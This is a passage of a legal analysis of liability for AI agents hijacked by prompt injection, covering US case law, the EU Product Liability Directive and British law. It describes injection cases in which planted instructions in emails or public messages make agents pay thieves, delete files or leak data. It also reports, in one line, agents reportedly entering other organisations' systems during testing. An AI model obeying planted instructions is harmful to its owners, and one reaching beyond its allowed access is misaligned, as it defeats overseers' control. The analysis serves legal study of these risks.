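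New York was harder to predict. In 2001 its highest court, the Court of Appeals, had held that gun makers did not owe shooting victims a duty to market and distribute guns carefully. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit asked that court whether carmakers owed cities a duty of care. It noted that the earlier case involved products that "work too well", whereas the cities said these cars lacked adequate protection against theft. The New York court agreed to answer, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged it not to create a duty based on foreseeability alone. The Chamber lists the case as settled on April 3, 2026, so New York still has no ruling on the question.

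Other claims have settled. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $145 million agreement with car owners (Clough, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, 2026). Kansas City agreed to settle in September as part of a nationwide deal (Tony's Kansas City, *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout*, 2026). These agreements do not decide whether the cars were defective, but they show that the makers did not want to rely solely on the superseding-cause defence.

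In December 2025 the companies also promised a group of state attorneys general that they would fit a zinc sleeve around the ignition of eligible cars, at a cost that could exceed $500 million. They had already issued a software update, but thieves stole one man's car nine times, seven of them after he got the update (Fortune, 2025). An agent's maker can change its product far more cheaply, but its fix may also stop only the attacks the maker has already seen.

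Insurers are suing Kia and Hyundai to recover what they paid on stolen cars. A federal appeals court let them pursue the companies' South Korean parents, in a ruling about where the parents can be sued (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). An insurer that had covered thousands of hijacks of an AI agent could likewise sue the agent's maker. It could afford experts that an owner who lost $300 could not, although it would face the same economic loss rule.

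### Cars that no criminal had hacked

In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2015), owners of Toyota, Ford and General Motors cars sued because hackers might take control of the cars' computers. None said that anyone had hacked their car, but they argued that they had overpaid for vehicles with a hidden weakness. A federal court in California dismissed the case because the risk was speculative, and an appeals court agreed in 2017.

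The owners in *Flynn v. FCA* had better evidence of a weakness. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and the maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued over the entertainment system that had let the researchers in. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit held that the owners lacked standing because they had not shown the actual injury required to sue in federal court. Once the defendants challenged the claim that buyers had overpaid, the owners had to support it with evidence, and they did not. The researchers' demonstration was the only known hack of one of the company's vehicles.

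A customer who used Copilot before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak is in a similar position. The flaw was real, but Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, and a federal court would probably want evidence that someone had taken this customer's data or that the product was worth less than its price. The owner who paid a thief $88,000 can show an actual loss. Neither *Cahen* nor *Flynn* held that the car's design was acceptable, so neither case helps a maker defend its design against an actual victim.

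### Whether a hijacked agent is more like a gun or an ignition

One way to reconcile these results is to ask whether the criminal was the product's user. Ferri used the guns himself, and they worked as he intended. The cockpit door and the ignition failed to stop people their users wanted to keep out. A hijacked mail assistant belongs with the door and the ignition, because it carries out an attacker's instructions while the owner is still its user.

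The distinction depends more on the claim than on the type of product. In *Cincinnati v. Beretta* (2002), Ohio's highest court let the city pursue a claim that gun makers had left out feasible devices to prevent unauthorised use. Although the product was a gun, the complaint was about a missing lock. An agent can also be a criminal's tool, as a gun can be. If a fraudster subscribes to the mail assistant and uses it to write thousands of fake invoices, the assistant does what its user wants, and people who lose money to those invoices would have to overcome *Gaines-Tabb*.

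The agents that moved tokens out of the Grok-linked wallet are harder to classify. Their makers let them respond to public messages, so the attacker was in a sense one of their intended users. But he was not supposed to have any control over the wallet, and the agents lacked a safeguard limiting what a stranger's message could do.

The maker has a serious objection to this comparison. An immobiliser does not make a car less useful, whereas an agent is useful because it reads text and acts on it, and an attacker exploits that same ability. Ammonium nitrate is similar, since it is a good fertiliser that also makes a good explosive. The maker might argue that a court should blame the criminal when a product's dangerous property cannot be separated from its useful one.

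A door is useful because it opens and a car because it starts, and criminals exploit both properties. A lock differs from fertiliser because it can let one person in and keep another out, while a bag of ammonium nitrate works the same way for a farmer and a bomber. The language model inside an agent is in some ways like the fertiliser, since it cannot reliably tell the owner's request from a thief's email. The agent as a whole is more like the lock, because a list of approved suppliers kept outside the model works however cleverly the thief writes the email.

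The objection is stronger for an agent whose job is to act on strangers' instructions in ways nobody can list in advance, such as a coding agent that follows the installation guide for someone else's software. Even there, the difficulty is finding a better design that still does the job, as it was for Shears with his loader. That difficulty does not make the thief a superseding cause. Treating this as a causation problem would protect every maker, including one that had left out a supplier list for no good reason.

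The ignition comparison also makes the claimant's case look easier than it is. Kia and Hyundai had left out immobilisers, which nearly all their competitors used. The maker of an agent may have trained its model to resist prompt injection and limited the payments the agent could make, and still lost to an attacker who kept trying. A jury could decide that such an agent is like a car with a decent immobiliser that a very skilled thief defeated, and that its design was reasonable.

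### Foreseeability when the maker has tested for injection

Kia and Hyundai had praised immobilisers in filings to regulators, and the Sixth Circuit took this as a sign that the companies knew their cars would be easy to steal without immobilisers. A developer that publishes an attack success rate provides stronger evidence of what it knew, because it has measured how often attackers can take over its product.

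Such a developer can hardly call a hijack unforeseeable, but it may argue that any one planted instruction was too unlikely to succeed to be worth planning for. If one in 10,000 succeeds and a million customers each receive two a year, there will be about 200 hijacks a year. The developer can be almost certain that some customers will lose money, even though it cannot know which ones. A court would still have to decide whether 200 hijacks make the design defective.

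When the maker learned of a danger also matters. Kia and Hyundai argued that nobody could have foreseen a social media craze for stealing cars. The court gave the craze no weight for either side in the design claims, because it began years after the companies had made the stolen cars, and a maker need not foresee exactly how thefts will lead to accidents. An agent that its maker hosts and updates is different, because if a court judges the version running at the time of the hijack, attacks the maker learned about the week before also count.

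Attack tests usually measure whether an agent obeys a planted instruction, not what the attacker does afterwards. The loss is immediate when the mail assistant sends money to a thief, but if it forwards the firm's bank letters, the thief may use them a month later to impersonate the firm and cheat one of its customers. Moshi and Strench had a federal statistic to connect thefts with crashes. The cheated customer would need similar evidence connecting stolen letters with fraud, which attack success rates don't provide.

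Courts limit liability for a chain of events, even when each step follows from the last. Hellerstein later dismissed a negligence claim against United Airlines over the collapse of Tower 7 at the World Trade Center. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) quotes his reasoning. Terrorists had passed through a checkpoint in Portland, Maine, flown to Boston, gone through another airline's security and hijacked that airline's plane. The plane hit Tower 1, whose collapse brought down Tower 7. He held that United could not have been expected to anticipate this sequence of events. If an attacker hijacked one company's bot, used it to corrupt a second company's software and then robbed a third company's customer, that customer would have a similar problem suing the first company.

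In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that courts hearing negligence cases over autonomous agents should ask about general categories of harm, not the exact path that led to an injury. Under this approach, a developer should foresee that its agent may hurt people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Abungu argues that developers chose to build systems that are hard to predict, so they should not benefit when those systems do something surprising. The proposal covers only personal injury, and courts would still examine the facts in detail when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness caused the harm.

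Injection claimants need this reform less than most. A developer might plausibly be surprised that its agent switched on a stove at night, but it could hardly be surprised that a stranger tried to hijack the agent. A new technique, such as hiding text in a file type nobody had thought to test, can still surprise a developer. Under the reasoning in *Moshi* and the September 11 case, the technique's novelty would not break the chain of causation, because the developer could foresee the general danger. Novelty would help the developer more in arguing that no better design was available at the time.

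## Defectiveness under European and British law

The European Union's new rules on defective products will make it much harder for the mail assistant's maker to blame the thief. They also confirm that software is a product and help claimants get evidence from the maker. But they cover so few kinds of loss that the owner who paid the thief $88,000 would recover nothing under them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage that their defective products cause. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union corrected from 9 December in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

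### Which countries have adopted it

Each member state has to transpose the directive, or write it into national law, by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that three of the 27 states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished. Twelve had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

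Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December its government had not introduced a bill.

A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, even when a state has missed the deadline for putting it into national law. A Spanish court would have to apply Spain's existing law, interpreting it as far as possible to match the Directive. The claimant might also have a claim against Spain for missing the deadline.

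### Software as a product

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software among the products the Directive covers. According to Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles and help courts interpret them, it makes no difference whether software sits on a device or reaches the customer as an online service. The mail assistant is therefore a product even though its owner rents it by the month. But information is not a product, so a claim over the contents of an e-book would fail, much as the mushroom hunters' claim did in California.

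The company that built the assistant is its manufacturer, and so is any company that sells it under its own name. The developer of the language model supplied a component. Under Article 8, the developer is liable alongside the builder if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the builder's design, for instance in the decision to let the model pay strangers. American law limits a component maker's liability in a similar way, but there the claimant has to prove that the component maker is liable.

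If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many makers of AI agents are, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in return for personal data usually counts as commercial. If a company builds a hobbyist's published agent code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code and the hobbyist is not.

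### Stolen money and business data

Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so a company that owns a mail assistant cannot. A sole trader can claim, but not for a payment to a thief, because recital 24 excludes "pure economic loss". ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also concludes that money lost through an agent falls outside the rules. The accounting firm's client would recover nothing for the stolen money even if the client were a private person. This exclusion resembles the American economic loss rule but leaves less room to argue for recovery.

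The rules on compensation are stricter for data than for objects. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and for family photographs can claim if a defective product destroys it, because the laptop isn't used exclusively for work. If a hijacked agent deletes an address book that holds both clients and friends, the freelancer can't claim for the loss, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. The European Union's legislators added this exclusion to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

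Article 6 also does not cover leaked data, since recital 20 distinguishes destroying data from leaking them. A victim of a flaw like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak would have to rely on data protection law, which the Directive leaves unchanged.

The clearest remaining claim over prompt injection is a consumer's. Suppose the maker also sells the mail assistant to private customers, and one of them lets it manage her online storage. An instruction planted in an email causes the assistant to delete ten years of family photographs. She can claim the cost of recovering them. If she can restore them from a backup for free, she may have no loss she can claim for, and compensation for distress depends on her country's law. The Directive sets no minimum claim, having dropped the old €500 threshold for property damage.

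She might recover stolen money indirectly, because Article 6 covers all material losses that result from the damage it lists. A planted instruction might make the assistant change her landlord's account number in her private contacts, so that she pays her rent to the thief. She could then argue that the altered contact was corrupted data and that the lost rent resulted from it. If the assistant had itself sent the rent to the thief, it would have corrupted no data. A court might reject that distinction as too odd, although the wording supports it.

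Claimants can still use national law for everything else. French law compensates purely financial loss caused by someone's fault, but German tort law mostly does not, so a German business would look first to its contract with the maker.

### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 makes this an objective standard, based on what the public at large is entitled to expect. Evidence of what people actually believe therefore matters less than in an American consumer-expectations case. Even if surveys showed that most people assumed agents get hijacked, that would not entitle a maker to sell agents that do. A particular buyer's knowledge does not matter either, which helps a bystander who suffers a loss because of someone else's agent.

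A court must take all circumstances into account. Article 7 lists several, including the product's design and presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to continue learning, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A claimant does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design, but a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, which gives the maker some protection. A rival assistant that asks before deleting files would be useful evidence for the private customer, but she could not rely only on the rival being safer.

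Recital 32 comes close to naming prompt injection by providing that a product can be defective because of a "cybersecurity vulnerability", for example if it fails to meet safety-relevant security requirements. The word "can" means that a successful hijack does not prove a defect by itself. The recital also holds a manufacturer responsible for harmful behaviour if it designed a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could have guessed the model would obey a strange phrase.

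Security legislation will make the standard more definite. Kiefer explains in *Software providers beware* that a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can amount to a defect. Most of the Act's duties start only in December 2027, and it may not cover an assistant that runs entirely as a cloud service. Where it applies, it requires products to be secure by default, so a maker would find it hard to defend an assistant whose confined mode is switched off at installation.

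Under Recital 31, no warning is enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court may consider a warning such as "This assistant may follow instructions hidden in emails" as part of the product's presentation, but the warning cannot make up for a design that is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A maker should also foresee that users will lose concentration. The recital's example is a person operating machinery, and someone approving an agent's sixtieth request of the day is in much the same state.

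If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, Article 7 requires the court to consider any failure to do so. The same applies to a separately sold prompt injection filter that lets an attack through, because stopping such attacks is its only purpose. The failure is one circumstance among others, so the filter's maker could still point to what it had promised and how strong the attack was.

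### Evidence and presumptions

The maker of a hosted agent holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, if the private customer presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

This is a considerable change in countries where a litigant could rarely demand the other side's documents. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the defendant must create by compiling information it holds, such as a table of every test in which the assistant deleted files on a stranger's instructions. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order the creation of such documents, while Finland's would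 let courts decide only how a party presents existing evidence.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier with presumptions that the maker may rebut. A court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. Under Recital 46, a product without legally required logging fails to meet such a rule.

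The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An assistant that deletes a customer's photograph collection after reading a stranger's email seems similar, and the customer can make that comparison without explaining how the model works. The maker will answer that the model worked as all such models do. That defense will probably be weak when no user could have wanted the result, and stronger when the email or other content that misled the assistant would also have misled a careful person.

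Causation is also easier to prove. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The minimum of 42% from the earlier comparison of two Claude models was too low for an American claimant with no other evidence to prove causation. Under Article 10, the maker would have to disprove causation, and the 42% figure does not disprove it.

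A last presumption applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system's features make the proof hard. The lower standard matters most in countries that normally require a high degree of probability. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's aim of equal protection everywhere.

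### The thief and the small print

Article 13 removes the defence that dominates American cases about crime. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker's liability is not reduced. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". Some American states would reduce the award by the thief's share of the fault, but the private customer in Europe can recover her whole loss from the maker.

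She must still prove the defect first. Recital 55 applies to a vulnerability that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so it leaves open how much resistance to injection the public is entitled to.

Her carelessness can reduce the award or defeat it. The recital's example is a person who negligently fails to install an update, which would hardly ever happen with a hosted agent because the maker installs the updates. A maker would more likely argue that she approved the deletion. As in America, that argument works only if the request showed her what she was approving. If it did not, she can cite recital 31, since the maker should have foreseen that people would click to approve.

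Article 15 forbids any contract term that limits or excludes this liability, and recital 56 also rules out financial ceilings in national law. A clause capping the maker's liability at a year's fees would not limit the claim for the photographs, but it could still bind the business that lost $88,000, because Article 15 protects only claims under the Directive.

### When an updated agent is placed on the market

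Many agents were on sale before the new rules began to apply. "Placing on the market" means making a product available in the Union for the first time. Each toaster is placed on the market separately, but a hosted agent isn't sold in units. A maker that launched its assistant in March 2026 could therefore argue that even later customers are using a product placed on the market that March, before the new rules applied.

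A customer who subscribes in January 2027 can fairly answer that the maker first supplied the assistant to her that month, just as a shop might sell her a new toaster of an old model. A customer who subscribed in March 2026 and kept her subscription has a harder case and would need to rely on an update.

Under recital 40, if an update substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as reaching the market when the update happens. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a modification or update after the starting date may bring an older product under the new rules. An ordinary security patch probably would not. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4 only if both of these are true:

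1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Suppose the assistant could only summarise mail in March 2026, and in February 2027 the maker lets it delete files and make payments. That update changes the assistant's purpose and creates new hazards, so the new rules should apply from February, unless the maker foresaw the change in its first risk assessment. If the maker only replaces the model with one that is harder to hijack, the risk falls and the old rules may continue to apply. The old rules are worse for the customer because they do not expressly cover lost data, and lawyers dispute whether those rules cover software.

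Once the new rules apply, the date matters much less. Under Article 7, courts look to the moment the product left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A court can therefore judge a hosted agent by the version running when the hijack happened. American law has not settled on that approach, though it is more sensible than the alternatives. Under Article 11, a manufacturer also cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software, or a lack of security updates, within its control.

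### A known flaw that nobody can remove

A maker has a defence under Article 11 if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was in the maker's control, regardless of what the maker knew. Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several other countries are keeping the defence, according to Freeman and colleagues, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

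The defence does not fit prompt injection, a well-known danger that nobody can eliminate. English judges have given two answers to whether a product can be defective because of a known danger its maker could not avoid. The judges were applying the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into British law and defines a defect in nearly the same words as Article 7.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people claimed compensation because transfused blood or blood products had infected them with hepatitis C. The medical profession knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but when some of the claimants were infected, no test could detect it. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective because the public had not been told of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. It made no difference that the blood service could not have avoided the infection.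 The defence for undiscoverable defects also failed, since the blood service knew of the danger even though it could not tell which bags were infected.

Similarly, an agent's maker knows that some planted instructions will work but cannot tell which. If a thief uses a new trick, such as text hidden in an unusual type of file, the maker will say the defect was the agent's weakness to that trick, which nobody could have found. On Burton's reasoning, the claimant can answer that the defect is the agent's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, which everyone in the industry knew about.

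Later judges moved away from part of this reasoning. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a man's artificial hip broke about three years after his operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that a court may consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk, the product's benefits, and the warnings that came with it. He found that the hip was not defective. *Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned more than 300 people with metal-on-metal hips, which shed tiny particles that can damage tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews held that this tendency was not in itself a defect, because all such hips have it. The claimants had to show that the hip was abnormally risky compared with others, and they failed.

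The mail assistant is more like the hips than the blood, because every copy has the same weakness, whereas an infected bag of blood differed from the clean bags around it. A court following *Gee* would compare the assistant's risk with that of other products doing the same work, and could count the hours of labour it saves in the maker's favour.

The disagreement affects only some cases, because much of the danger is avoidable. An assistant that deletes ten years of photographs without asking would probably be defective on either approach, since the maker could have required confirmation or kept deleted files for a month. The approaches differ when a maker has taken both precautions and chosen the most resistant model it could buy, but a clever attacker still succeeds. The customer would then have a strong claim under *A* but would probably lose under *Wilkes* and *Gee*.

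English decisions do not bind courts in the EU. The claimant's best argument for *A* is that the legislators wrote a defence for undiscoverable defects but none for unpreventable ones. The maker can reply that Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, which should include whether a safer product was possible. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a view closer to the maker's in a 2009 case about airbags that went off without a crash. It held that if makers cannot remove a risk even with the best available knowledge, a court should weigh that risk against the product's benefits to decide whether the product should have been sold at all. On that view, a court could find that an agent with unlimited access to its owner's savings is defective, but that a mail assistant with the same remaining weakness is not.

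### Britain after Brexit

Great Britain does not have to adopt the new Directive, so the 1987 Act still applies there. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software supplied over the internet counts. It covers damage to private property exceeding £275 and does not mention data. A customer in Birmingham who lost her photographs would have to argue first that the assistant is a product and then that digital photographs are property.

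CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must implement the Directive by the same deadline as the member states. A customer in Belfast may therefore be much better off.

The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. It can only recommend changes, which Parliament would have to enact. The Commission will have to choose between copying the Directive, which would spare companies from working under two systems, and proposing different rules. If it wants to help the victims of hijacked agents, the more useful reform would be to widen the kinds of loss the Act covers, because even the Directive does little for them in that respect.

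### The argument over new European rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in national courts when an AI system caused harm. The directive could have helped businesses as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The debate over AI liability rules returned after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got into other organisations' systems during testing. In October 2026 the parties in the European Parliament that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants an act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari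 of the centre-right replied that the Union already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

According to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient. The division is not entirely along party lines, since Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, is among those who have talked about gaps in the law.

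Kokalari's answer does not address people who have already lost money, because the AI Act lets regulators demand information from companies and fine them, but the fines do not go to victims. Van Sparrentak's proposal would fill a gap, since a maker that is still testing an agent may not yet have placed it on the market. However, neither side's argument depends on hijacked products that are already on sale. A new act modelled on the 2022 proposal would make it easier for the mail assistant's owner to prove the maker's fault, but it would lead to compensation for the $88,000 only in countries whose law already covers purely financial loss.
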